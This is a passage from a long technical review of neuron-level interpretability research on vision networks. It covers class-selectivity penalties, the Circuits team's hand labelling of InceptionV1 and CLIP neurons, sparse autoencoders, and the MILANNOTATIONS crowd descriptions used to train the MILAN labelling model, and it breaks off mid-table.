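ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at α = −1, and fell below its usual level only when mean selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or less. It was the only one of the three networks that improved with less selectivity, so only its results support the paper's title, which calls selectivity harmful. The results for the other two show only that they could do without most of their selectivity.

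Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. At α = 5, ResNet18 classified only about 25% of photographs correctly. In ResNet20, the reward for selectivity also left many neurons "dead", meaning they never responded to anything. Leavitt and Morcos replaced ReLU with a version that lets some of each negative value through, which revived all the dead neurons, but accuracy still fell.

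The effect of the penalty depended on the layer. Applying it to only the first three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy and made little or no difference to ResNet20's. Applying it to only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, over a narrow range of α, and lowered ResNet20's. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity is less necessary in early layers than in late ones. The evidence that networks can do without selectivity is therefore weakest for the late layers, which contain most of the object detectors.

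### Had the selectivity moved into mixtures?

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading what a selective neuron detects over many neurons, as in the rotation experiment with Network Dissection. Each neuron would then look unselective, but certain combinations of them would be as selective as before.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had merely rotated the neurons. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the mixtures of neurons in one network that best match mixtures in another. Rotating the neurons does not change its result, so if the penalty had done only that, a penalised network would resemble an ordinary network as closely as it resembled another penalised one. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, at every strength of penalty except the weakest in ResNet18.

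That shows that the networks had changed by more than a rotation, but not that the selectivity was gone. For the second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that made its mixtures as selective as possible. The best rotation recovered less selectivity in networks trained with a stronger penalty.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best rotation recovered about the same selectivity whatever the penalty. Some of this is unavoidable. The output layer calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the values it receives, so if the scores are accurate, the layer just before it must contain mixtures of neurons that favour particular classes. In the late layers, the penalty may have done little more than move selectivity from single neurons into mixtures.

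### A snow detector is not a ski resort detector

The penalty applies to neurons that favour one output class, not to neurons that people can name. The two overlap to a degree that depends on how many classes contain the concept. If a neuron responds equally strongly to k of K classes and not at all to the rest, its selectivity is

(K − k) ÷ (K + k − 2).

In a classifier with 200 kinds of scene, a neuron that responds only to ski resorts scores 1 for class selectivity. A snow detector that responds to half of all the classes scores 0.34, about the same as the average neuron in the ordinary ResNet18. But a snow detector that responds to only ten classes still scores 0.91, so the training penalty would penalise it almost as much as the ski resort neuron.

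The penalty probably suppressed some nameable neurons and spared others. Leavitt and Morcos measured only how neurons responded to output classes, so nobody knows how many nameable neurons were left. The most informative case is the ResNet20 with a mean selectivity of about 0.01. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, and a neuron that responded only to animals, and equally to all six, would score 0.29. With a mean of 0.01, at most about 3% of the neurons could be that selective. This network must have worked almost entirely without detectors for animals, wheels or wings, and it lost two points of accuracy. It could still have had plenty of neurons for edges and colours, which occur in every class.

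CIFAR-10 is an easy test, however, with ten classes and tiny pictures. A network may also still depend on a kind of neuron that it could have learned to do without. The AlexNet that lost 50 points on waterfalls when researchers removed one neuron was using that neuron, even if another AlexNet could learn to recognise waterfalls without one. Someone explaining a particular classifier's answers needs to know which neurons it uses, while knowing which kinds it needed in order to learn matters more for designing the next classifier.

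### Needed early in training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) is the best reply to the 2020 study, and both researchers from that study contributed to it. The team asked why networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. They used a 50-layer ResNet and the full ImageNet, which also answers part of the objection about small datasets.

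Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training photographs). It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers only, with α = −20. Networks penalised from the start were significantly less accurate, but those penalised from the fifth epoch onwards, or even after just one epoch, were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that early in training, when the layers still represent images in similar ways, the late layers take crude class-selective features directly from earlier ones. The selective neurons that remain in the earlier layers after training would then be mostly left over from that stage.

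The evidence that selectivity is critical at the start of training is weaker than it sounds, because only a strong penalty that began at the start and stayed on did lasting damage. Penalising selectivity from the start with α = −1 made little difference. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the strong penalty after four epochs, the network had caught up by epoch 20.

Ranadive and colleagues also removed neurons from fully trained networks. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective neurons first did more damage than removing neurons in random order, but in the early and middle layers it did less. This is some of the clearest evidence that selective neurons matter more than others in the same part of a network, but it covers only selectivity for output classes in the layers closest to the output.

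### Damaged and doctored photographs

Selectivity affects accuracy on corrupted photographs as well as clean ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested their networks on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. With α = −2, ResNet18's average accuracy on these photographs rose from 13.5% to 17%, and its accuracy rose for every kind of corruption.

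However, lower selectivity made networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Training on adversarial photographs also made neurons more selective, while a training method designed to help with corrupted photographs made them less selective. The researchers suggest that in less selective networks, more neurons react consistently to any change in the image, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Whether selectivity is harmful therefore depends on the kind of image changes the network has to withstand.

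### What would count as evidence

These experiments stem from a wider complaint that researchers trust neurons that look meaningful without checking that they matter. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that a vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They repeat the example of a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A method that generates the neuron's "ideal" image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it.

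They then improve a hypothesis step by step. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to test. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them would not show that they do anything. Predicting that accuracy will fall when researchers remove them is better. The strongest version specifies which images the network should classify less accurately, and by how much. For example, removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so the more selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on mixtures of neurons that respond to curves. If so, removing such a mixture should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

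The earlier ablations don't meet this standard. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared single neurons with mixtures in 2018, but they picked the mixtures at random, not for responding to the same thing as the neuron. The selectivity penalty doesn't meet the standard either, because it concerns output classes, not features such as curves. It supports the warning against assuming that selective neurons explain a network, but Leavitt and Morcos go too far in calling them a possible "red herring", since removing a few of them can ruin accuracy on a class.

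### Training for neurons that people can name

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) trained networks to discourage monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature. They identified these neurons without using human concepts, by flagging a neuron when its response was unusually far from its own average. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by between 0.1 and 0.3 points in three sizes of Swin, a vision transformer. This small gain may have another cause, since two simpler methods came within 0.1 points of it on the two smaller networks. However, Wang and colleagues found that these simpler methods made neurons more monosemantic in the largest network.

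Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, come closer to testing whether nameable neurons help accuracy. They rewarded networks for having at least one neuron that an automatic labelling method judged similar in meaning to each concept in Broden's list. On Places365, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.3%, and the number of clearly labelled neurons in the layer they trained rose from 106 to 148. ResNet50's accuracy went from 49.1% to 49.3%, which is within the variation between runs, while its number of labelled neurons fell from 544 to 361. That number could fall because the reward was for covering many concepts, which a large network can do with fewer labelled neurons.

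*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) encourages class selectivity instead of penalising it, using gates that let a neuron's response through only for the one or few classes assigned to it. The paper reports that this helped to locate objects and detect adversarial images.

Neurons can also become more useful as a group without becoming more selective. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained a vision transformer so that neighbouring neurons on an imaginary grid had similar weights. They took the 16 neurons that responded most to a class, recorded their values for a picture of that class, and inserted those values while the network processed another picture. This changed the class score 2.79 times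 as much as copying random neurons did, compared with 1.68 times in an ordinary transformer. Single neurons remained equally selective, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, again based on output classes, may miss neurons for textures and parts.

*Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, says it is unsettled whether to encourage or suppress monosemantic neurons. There may be no general answer, because networks can perform equally well with more or fewer of these neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made small artificial networks more monosemantic without increasing loss, just by steering training towards a different solution. Giving each layer more neurons also increased monosemanticity, but required more computation.

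Other researchers split neurons after training instead of changing how the network is trained. *MonoQPM* (2026) takes a classifier designed to be interpretable and splits each feature that responds to several unrelated things into single concepts. Each class then depends only on the concepts it shows, and the classifier can guarantee a given accuracy with a shorter list of possible answers. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits the neurons of ordinary trained networks into parts that each come closer to responding to a single concept. Together, the parts reproduce each neuron's original response exactly, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

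## Researchers labelling neurons by hand in InceptionV1 and CLIP

A team at OpenAI that included Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh studied neurons much more closely than the crowd workers of 2015, who described each neuron from its 60 strongest exemplar images, or Network Dissection, which can only choose labels from a list. For a series of articles called Circuits, which began in 2020, they went through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, using photographs, drawings and the network's weights, and described what they found in their own words. Distill, the online journal that ran the series, considered InceptionV1's around 10,000 neurons few enough for a group to tackle. By mid-2020 the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well.

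### A thousand neurons in families

The team's overview of early vision covers InceptionV1's first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons. They grouped these into families of neurons that respond to variants of the same thing, such as lines at different angles. Dynamically Typed's newsletter item about this work, *Distill*, reports that 85% of the neurons in the first layer belong to two families, one for lines and one for contrasting colours. The fifth layer has more than a dozen families, including detectors for small heads and for loops.

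In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 80% of early vision. If he meant these five layers, around 210 of their neurons were still unexplained, and about 2,150 of the 3,000 neurons that the team understood would be in the later layers. Those layers have roughly 9,000 neurons, so the team would have understood only about 24% of the neurons there, although the later layers contain most of the detectors for dogs, cars and other objects.

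The team wrote whole articles about some of the neurons they had explained, but looked at many of the others for only a few minutes. They suspected that some of the families were real groupings in the network, but regarded many as merely convenient categories. The fifth layer was especially awkward because some of its neurons seemed to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

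It helped that the team could describe neurons in any words they liked. For one neuron in the fifth layer, Network Dissection's best match was a cat, but the team concluded that the neuron responds to whiskers pointing left. They also found an unexpected family of neurons, the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other. This pattern often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that these neurons confused them at first.

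### Seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors

Ten neurons in the fifth layer respond to curves, each at a different angle. The team made them a test case because researchers disagreed about whether neurons really detect what they seem to detect, and because a computer can draw any number of curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, describe most of the experiments, and Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence:

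| Evidence | What the team did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Adjusted an image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible | The result was always a curve |
| Photographs | Sampled ImageNet images at every level of response | Clear curves gave strong responses, and flat or tilted ones gave weaker responses |
| Drawings | Varied the radius, angle and colour of drawn curves | Responses reached 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs |
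| Tuning curves | Rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons | As that neuron's response faded, the next neuron's began |
| Incoming weights | Examined how earlier neurons drive the curve detector | The weights describe a way of detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | Examined which later neurons use the curve detector | Its users include detectors for circles and spirals |
| Hand-written weights | Built curve detectors from scratch | They responded much like the learned ones |

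To interpret the incoming weights, Olah and colleagues had to know what the earlier neurons respond to. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of them to each curve detector in the fifth layer. If two connected neurons respond to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve along a single arc. If they respond to opposite angles, the weights are negative. The team found no sign in the weights that the neurons detect anything else, although they could not explain many small weights.

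Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379, one of the ten, show clocks, so a labeller who saw only those photographs might have labelled it "clock". The drawings ruled out that label because the neuron responds just as readily to a bare drawn arc.

For the same neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly it had responded to them. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred angle. The groups corresponded closely to different levels of response, and nearly all the strongest responses were to curves.

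But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so most of the images that Cammarata classed as curves would produce a weak response or none. Gale and colleagues found the same problem with their monarch butterfly neuron. Cammarata and colleagues reply that a strong response affects the rest of the network more than a weak one, so each response should count in proportion to its size. Suppose that, across 100 image patches, a neuron's response is 1 for ten patches, 20 for one patch and 0 for the rest. The ten weak responses add up to 10, so the strong one supplies 20 of the total 30, or two thirds of the neuron's output.

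Counted this way, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output, a modest share for one of the best-studied neurons in any image classifier. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remainder to noisy images and labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions. When the team traced the neuron's response back through its weights, faint curves appeared in many images he had marked as unrelated. This check is somewhat circular because it shows only what activated the earlier neurons and relies on the team having correctly identified those neurons as line and curve detectors.

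### Replacing learned weights with written ones

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the most demanding of the seven tests. Olah wrote a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up from edges to lines to curves. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, says there were around 50,000 weights and that they were set without looking at the original network. The hand-written neurons responded to drawn curves at a range of angles and radii in roughly the same way as the learned ones.

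This is strong evidence that the team understood how the network detects a curve, but weaker evidence about how it classifies photographs, because the comparison used drawn curves. Shah notes that the hand-written version, unlike the original, could not handle varied colours and textures. Photographs vary in both, so a classifier would probably lose some accuracy if it used the hand-written neurons.

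In his talk, Olah said that removing a neuron that detects a head and neck facing right caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This comes close to the specific predictions that Leavitt and Morcos ask for, but he gave no figure for the size of the effect.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the ten curve detectors and spent months on them. They say that a complete investigation would fill a book. They also say that they understood the basics at first glance, and that a glance is usually enough to identify the main function of a family of neurons. But a first glance can mislead. Neuron 406 in the next layer looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. The researchers found from photographs that it responds to the round tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

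Labelling goes faster where neurons are near-copies of each other. The ten curve detectors have almost the same weights, rotated, and so do many of the neurons that feed them. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to be understood about fiftyfold. Neurons for objects such as beds have no such simple symmetry, so the months spent on curves may not indicate how long equally careful labelling would take in later layers. Olah and colleagues say only that they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons.

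### Cat faces and car fronts

Some neurons can't be described accurately with a short label, even after long study. Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer 4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

Olah and colleagues concluded that neuron 55 detects several unrelated things, including cats and cars. They had considered whether it might respond to something that cats and cars share, since headlights look a little like eyes. But the images generated for the neuron contained a whole cat's head with whiskers and, separately, the shiny metal and corners of a car.

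The label "cat" would be correct for many of this neuron's exemplar images, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it. Someone who removed the neuron to test its importance might measure the loss of accuracy on cats and never check cars. Someone trying to explain why the network classified a photograph as a sports car would dismiss a cat neuron as irrelevant. Longer labels help with a single neuron, but the possibilities multiply when neurons are connected. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible links between meanings.

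Olah and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4c of InceptionV1 that responds only to cars. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more things than it has neurons, which may explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things.

A layer of four neurons can illustrate how this works. Suppose that it represents each of six things by setting two of the neurons to 10. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each thing has a pair of its own, and each neuron responds to three unrelated things. If cars have neurons 1 and 2, the next layer can detect them by calculating

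max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 10),

which gives 10 for a car and 0 for any of the other five things. The scheme fails when the wrong things appear together. If dogs have neurons 1 and 3 and boats have neurons 2 and 4, a photograph of a dog on a boat activates all four neurons, and the calculation gives 10 with no car present. Superposition therefore works best for things that seldom share a photograph.

In this example, no single neuron can be accurately labelled "car", but the layer still represents cars. Ablating neuron 1 would make the network miss cars, dogs and one other thing. This would show that the neuron matters, but its importance would be unrelated to how easily people can name it.

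### Neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) applied similar methods to CLIP, which learned to match pictures from the internet with text. They studied the last convolutional layer of its image-processing half in four versions of the model. Many neurons there respond to a subject in any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the written word "spider". Others respond to particular emotions, regions of the world, art styles or holidays.

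Goh and colleagues labelled each neuron after looking at hundreds of images that activated it, as well as generated images. They also turned English words into pictures and recorded which words activated each neuron most. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 38 (76%) interpretable, nine polysemantic with recognisable parts, and three uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true interpretable share could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The 76% matches the earlier figure for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but independent raters approved the AlexNet descriptions, whereas Goh and colleagues judged their own understanding.

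For a few neurons, Cammarata repeated the blind sorting he had done for curves, labelling more than 1,500 images in total. One neuron responds to Donald Trump, and more than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to him. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

A neuron that the researchers associate with East Africa responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength responses are far more common and mostly reflect the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A label based only on the images that activate it most strongly would leave out ethnicity, which is what someone auditing the model for bias would most need to know about.

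Labellers also need to know about the subject a neuron responds to. This version of CLIP has three neurons for different parts of Africa. An image generated for one of them contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers discovered was a South African television drama. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* acknowledges that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate how the other two differ. Even counting the neurons for regions of the world took judgement. The researchers estimated that these neurons make up about 4% of the layer on a fairly strict definition, and up to 8% on a looser one.

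Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to things that are only superficially related, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suggest that such neurons may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the written words apart, but they do not rule out coincidence.

CLIP can also recognise things for which nobody has found a neuron. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, says that the model can often tell whether a photograph was taken in San Francisco. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor any sensible combination such as "California" plus "city". Labelling every neuron would therefore not explain this ability.

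Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise each ImageNet category from a weighted sum of only three CLIP neurons on average. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of photographs. This accuracy is poor by current standards, but remarkable for so few neurons per category out of roughly 2,560 in the layer. Many of the chosen neurons had sensible labels, such as the bird neurons that counted towards bald eagles and magpies. However, as in the ski resort experiment, the procedure picked neurons for their usefulness, not for their labels.

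### Fooling CLIP with written words

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else might change how the model classifies it. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing the same text eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. When the text was "trash", a classifier built on CLIP's neurons labelled 95.4% of the photographs "waste container". It labelled 62.2% "great white shark" when the text was "shark", 46.5% "Siamese cat" when it was "meow", and 36.4% "piggy bank" when it was dollar signs. Handwritten notes on real objects often changed the label too. For example, an apple with a note saying "iPod" was classified as an iPod.

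The researchers searched for words that worked, so these rates are not typical of written words in general. They found the attacks for waste containers, Siamese cats and piggy banks by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones sensitive to particular text. The neuron for piggy banks, for instance, also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. The researchers correctly predicted mistakes by studying what neurons respond to, and nobody would expect those mistakes from the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. The attacks don't prove that those neurons caused the mistakes, since printed text activates other neurons too.

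Shah objects to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod, because the model had to complete a caption with one category name, and a picture of an apple labelled "iPod" contains some evidence for both. He later reported that better-worded captions made such errors much less common. His objection applies less to the success rates above, which come from a classifier trained directly on the neurons, without captions.

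### What sparse autoencoders found in the same layers

If networks store some features across several neurons, a study that goes neuron by neuron will miss them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for such features in the five layers that the Circuits team had sorted into families. She used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that learn to rewrite a layer's responses as a sum of features:

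x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here x lists the neurons' responses at one position in an image, and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a fixed mixture of neurons that stands for one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Gorton allowed two to eight times as many features as neurons, but a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero for any given image. In the four-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would find six features, and the one for cars would be an equal mixture of neurons 1 and 2.

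Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps between the angles that their ten curve detectors cover, and thought that neurons responding to two different curves helped to fill them. Gorton later found features for single curves at several of the missing angles. The network had represented these curves, but no single neuron was dedicated to them, so even months of work on the curve neurons had not revealed them.

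Gorton also examined one of the double-curve neurons. It split into three features, one for each curve and one for both together. She suspected that the third was an error, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, which fits her suspicion.

The Circuits team had been unable to categorise one neuron in the second layer, which turned out to contribute to several features, including brightness gradients at various angles and colour contrast. Another neuron, which responds to object boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Its hand label was correct but had combined these two features into one.

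Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and she gives examples without counting how many neurons split cleanly. She also did not remove any features to test whether the network's accuracy depends on them. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the approach to later layers, 4a to 4e. He found examples of related features concentrated in the same branch of an Inception module, as curve detectors are in the five-pixel-wide filters of the fifth layer.

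Sparse autoencoders do not label the features they find, so Gorton still had to work out what each one responds to from generated images and photographs sampled at ten levels of response. Because there were up to eight times as many features as neurons, labelling them all by hand would take even longer than labelling the neurons. Later researchers have used machines to do the labelling.

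## Sixty thousand crowd-written descriptions

Training a system to describe neurons in ordinary language requires human descriptions. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues collected these for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* by paying crowd workers roughly $4,800 in total to describe about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, with three workers for each neuron. They published the descriptions as a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS. Each description took about 30 seconds, whereas the Circuits team had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. The three workers who described the same neuron often wrote quite different things.

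### Fifteen images and one sentence

Workers on Mechanical Turk described one neuron at a time from its 15 exemplar images, which had the active regions highlighted. They were told to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" in one sentence, and that the regions might show one thing or several, so someone who saw dog faces and cupcakes was supposed to mention both.

The task was much lighter than the one in the 2015 study, because workers saw far fewer images and did not have to mark the ones that did not fit their label. Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks on the platform and an approval rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short test, choosing the best description for each of two neurons from a VGG-16 that was not part of the dataset. These checks all took place before the work began, and Hernandez and colleagues do not report checking the individual descriptions.

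The dataset has no equivalent of the 2015 precision score because nobody marked the images that didn't fit a neuron's description. A neuron whose images have nothing obvious in common has three sentences describing it, just like a neuron whose images all show headlights.

### What it costs to repeat

A description earned the worker 8 cents. At 30 seconds each, that is $9.60 an hour, which was above the federal minimum wage in the United States. For 60,000 descriptions,

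60,000 × $0.08 = $4,800 and 60,000 × 30 seconds = 500 hours,

before Amazon's fees and the researchers' own time. The exact number of descriptions is uncertain. The neurons listed in the paper add up to 20,272, which makes 60,816 descriptions, while the project page gives 17,000 neurons and nearly 60,000 descriptions.

Some of what workers submit may be unusable. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which presents a rival labelling method, also paid 8 cents per response, but for rating descriptions. It admitted only workers with more than 10,000 approved tasks, yet still discarded about a quarter of the responses because the description a worker picked as best was not among those they had rated highest. If a quarter of written descriptions had to be discarded too, 60,000 good ones would take 80,000 attempts and cost $6,400.

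Many research groups could afford that once, but the dataset covers only part of the networks it samples. Workers described every convolutional neuron in two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365. In each of two 152-layer ResNets, they described only the neurons after the first layer and at the end of each of the four groups of blocks. That is 3,904 neurons per network, about 5% of the roughly 72,000 in each. The dataset also includes two copies of BigGAN, which generates pictures instead of classifying them.

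Coverage is just as thin in the seventh network, DINO, a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels. Workers described only the first 100 neurons in each of its 12 layers. According to code published by the research group ExplainableML, the network is ViT-S/8, the small version of the design, with patches eight pixels wide. In a standard transformer of this size, the fully connected part of each layer expands the 384 numbers that represent a patch to 1,536, then reduces them to 384 again. The first 100 neurons are 6.5% of the wider stage, or 26% of the narrower one. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so the first 100 should be as typical as any others, but a particular neuron, such as a face detector, would probably not be among them.

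At the same rates, and with three descriptions per neuron, more complete labelling would cost:

| Neurons to describe | Descriptions | Pay | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18,432 in the wider stages of DINO | 55,296 | $4,400 | 460 hours |
| All 72,000 or so in one ResNet | 216,000 | $17,300 | 1,800 hours |
| The same 3,904 in one ResNet, at 20 points during its training | 234,240 | $18,700 | 1,950 hours |

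Describing the remaining neurons in one small transformer would cost almost as much as the whole dataset did. Describing a sample of one ResNet's neurons throughout training would take about a year of full-time work, and a second training run would take as long again. In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) say that collecting such descriptions is costly at scale, and they train their method mainly on captioned photographs from the web.

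### Three people, one neuron

Some of the published examples show how differently people can describe the same 15 images:

| Neuron in | One worker | Another worker | A third worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth layer | "the legs of animals" | "legs of birds and animals" | "upper portion of animal legs" |
| ResNet, third group of blocks | "objects that are in pairs" | "two of the same object next to each other" | "the edge of two round things next to each other" |
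| ResNet, last group of blocks | "long, thin objects" | "chains, poles and animals" | "brown snakes" |
| AlexNet, second layer | "red objects" | "bright red and yellow objects" | "bright glowing areas that include yellow" |

For the neuron that responds to pairs, the first two workers' descriptions mean much the same thing and differ mainly in wording. That does no harm, because a reader would expect the same images from either one. The disagreement over "brown snakes" is substantive, because a neuron for long, thin objects should respond to a garden hose but one for brown snakes should not. Likewise, a ripe tomato fits "red objects" but not "bright glowing areas that include yellow".

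Most of these disagreements are about how general the label should be. The worker who wrote "brown snakes" may have named the most striking images, the one who wrote "chains, poles and animals" listed what was there, and the third looked for a common property. All three are reasonable responses to an instruction to summarise everything in the regions.

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts. The model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning and its neighbours. BERTScore then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text. If P is the average similarity of these matches for the words of one description, and R the average for the words of the other, the score is

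F = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Even unrelated English sentences score high on this scale, so researchers often rescale it:

rescaled score = (F − b) ÷ (1 − b),

where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. With b = 0.83, which is about right for the language model most often used for English, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.03/0.17, or 0.18. A rescaled score of 0 means that two descriptions are no more alike than random sentences, and identical descriptions score 1. The ExplainableML code rescales scores in this way for MILANNOTATIONS and gives rare words more weight. The figures from 2022 are almost certainly rescaled too, since some of the scores in the same paper are as low as 0.01.

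| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINO | 0.23 | – |

People's descriptions of a neuron are therefore more alike than random sentences, but not by much. It is impossible to tell from these numbers how much of the gap reflects meaning rather than wording. In one of the dataset's examples, a person described a neuron as "hands of a person" and a machine described it as "human hands", which means the same thing. In another, the person's description was "horizontal lines" and the machine's was "diagonal lines". These describe two different detectors, but the phrases have the same structure and differ only in their adjectives, which occur in similar sentences. A measure that matches words can easily rate the second pair as highly as the first.

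BERTScore also never takes the neuron's behaviour into account. Separating wording from substance would require checking whether two descriptions pick out the same images.

### A model that writes the descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues used the dataset to train MILAN, short for mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons. Given a neuron's 15 exemplar images and their highlighted regions, MILAN writes a phrase. An ordinary image-captioning model would choose the phrase that a person would be most likely to write, which favours bland ones such as "animals" that fit many neurons. MILAN instead looks for a phrase that is much more likely for this neuron than for neurons in general. If E stands for the exemplar images and d for a description, it aims to maximise the pointwise mutual information

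pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d).

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would write d after seeing these images, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d regardless of the neuron.

In practice, the formula overrates strange phrases. Almost nobody writes ungrammatical English, so p(d) is tiny for a garbled phrase and subtracting its logarithm gives a large bonus. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply the second term by a weight λ of 0.2. The effect shows up with some invented probabilities for the neuron that responds to grass near animals:

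| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | λ = 0 (ordinary caption) | λ = 0.2 (MILAN) | λ = 1 (full formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.1 | 0.05 | **−2.30** | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.04 | 0.0001 | −3.22 | **−1.38** | 5.99 |
| "grass animals nearness" | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −5.53 | **9.21** |

The highest score in each of the last three columns is in bold. Only the intermediate weight selects the description that is both specific and grammatical.

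Two trained models estimate the probabilities. A captioning model, adapted to take highlighted regions from 15 images at once, estimates p(d | E). Its image features come from a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. A small language model trained only on the text of the workers' descriptions estimates p(d). MILAN uses the captioning model to generate 50 likely phrases, then picks the one with the best weighted score. It does not use the weights of the network it is describing, so it can label neurons in any architecture that yields exemplar images.

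### Closer to people than people are to each other?

To test MILAN on unfamiliar networks, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on the descriptions from all but one network, then compared its output for the remaining one with what people had written. They did the same for Network Dissection and for an ordinary captioning model, which is MILAN without the second term:

| Network left out of training | Network Dissection | Captioning model | MILAN | Agreement between people |
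|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

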